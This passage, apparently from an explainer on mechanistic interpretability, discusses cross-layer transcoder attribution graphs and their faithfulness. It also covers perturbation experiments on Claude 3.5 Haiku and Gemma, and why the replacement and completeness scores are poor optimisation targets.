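The evidence from real models is less direct, because nobody knows their true mechanisms. In a CLT trained on GPT-2, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while PLTs trained the same way had about the same number in every layer. On several dozen prompts for Gemma-2-2B, nearly all of the CLT features' contribution to the top output came from the first two layers, whereas the PLT features' contribution was spread evenly across layers. Both results are consistent with CLTs moving computation into early layers, but they could also partly reflect CLTs merging features that a model repeats from layer to layer, as intended.

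One commenter on the blog post argued that this kind of unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about unusual inputs, and suggested testing the toy model on values other than +1 and −1. The reply was that two circuits can agree on every input and still work differently, as two methods of multiplication do. The dispute may not matter much for attribution graphs, because researchers use them to predict the effects of intervening inside the model, and the CLT graph of the toy model gets those effects wrong even on ordinary inputs.

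Ameisen and colleagues compared the effects of perturbations in the local replacement model and the original model. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), and the similarity fell over the following layers. The match was also slightly worse for larger CLTs, even though they have better replacement and completeness scores. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports that in the late layers of Gemma 3 4B, keeping only the strongest neurons predicts the MLP's response to small input changes at least as well as the Gemma Scope transcoder does.

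### Useful graphs with low scores

A low score usually does mean something is missing from the explanation. In the graph for the scrambled malware request, for example, error nodes hide how the model recognised the request as harmful.

Even so, researchers have found mechanisms in graphs with plenty of errors and confirmed them on the original model. One example is the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku on the prompt "calc: 36+59=", which was built with a CLT that has about twice the reconstruction error of the best CLT for the 18-layer model. The graph shows one path that estimates the size of the sum and another that works out its last digit. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, keeping the estimated size but giving the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, however, rather than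 the 92 expected from 6 + 6. The experiment therefore supported the two separate paths but not every detail.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used the method for a series of case studies on Haiku. Hanna and colleagues reproduced two of them on Gemma-2-2B. One uses the Dallas prompt, whose graph has features for Texas between "Dallas" and "Austin". When Hanna and colleagues multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to ten times their usual value, the top prediction changed from Austin (probability 0.44) to Sacramento (0.30). In the other case study, they suppressed the "Spanish" features in a sentence about Michael Jordan, and the model continued in English.

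Results like these are possible because a hypothesis usually concerns a small piece of the graph, such as "these features activate those, which raise this output". Errors elsewhere in the graph don't make the hypothesis false, and an experiment on the original model can test it. Other kinds of feature graph can also be useful despite a low score. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that the circuits Marks and colleagues interpreted have a faithfulness of only 0.21, which means they preserve roughly 21% of the model's performance on a task on their own. Marks and colleagues could still use these circuits to edit the model's behaviour.

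But the missing parts do affect the experiments. Switching a feature off often changes the output very little, so researchers, including Hanna and colleagues, push features to several times their normal strength in the opposite direction. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is necessary because the features capture only part of each mechanism. The published successes are also a selected group, so they don't show how often a low-scoring graph leads to a correct hypothesis.

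### Why the scores make poor targets

Ameisen and colleagues use the metrics to track whether changes to transcoder training help, and to flag prompts that the method handles badly, such as the malware request. They write that they don't treat the metrics as "fundamental quantities to be optimized". A score can serve both purposes without measuring understanding, as long as it goes up when transcoders miss less and down when a prompt produces mostly errors, with everything else held constant.

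If someone trained transcoders to maximise the replacement score, the easiest ways to raise it would be to activate more features, split them into narrower ones, or let early features write directly to the last layers so that paths have fewer steps. Each of these can raise the score while making the graph slower to read or less like the model. The toy CLT with its lookup table learned to write directly to the last layers even though it wasn't trained to maximise the score, and it has the highest replacement score possible.

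For this reason, Ameisen and colleagues separately evaluate whether people can interpret the features, whether the graph accounts for the output, and whether the model actually uses the mechanisms shown in the graph. The replacement and completeness scores are used for the second question. For the other two, the researchers rely on interpretability tests of the features, readers' judgement, and perturbing the original model.
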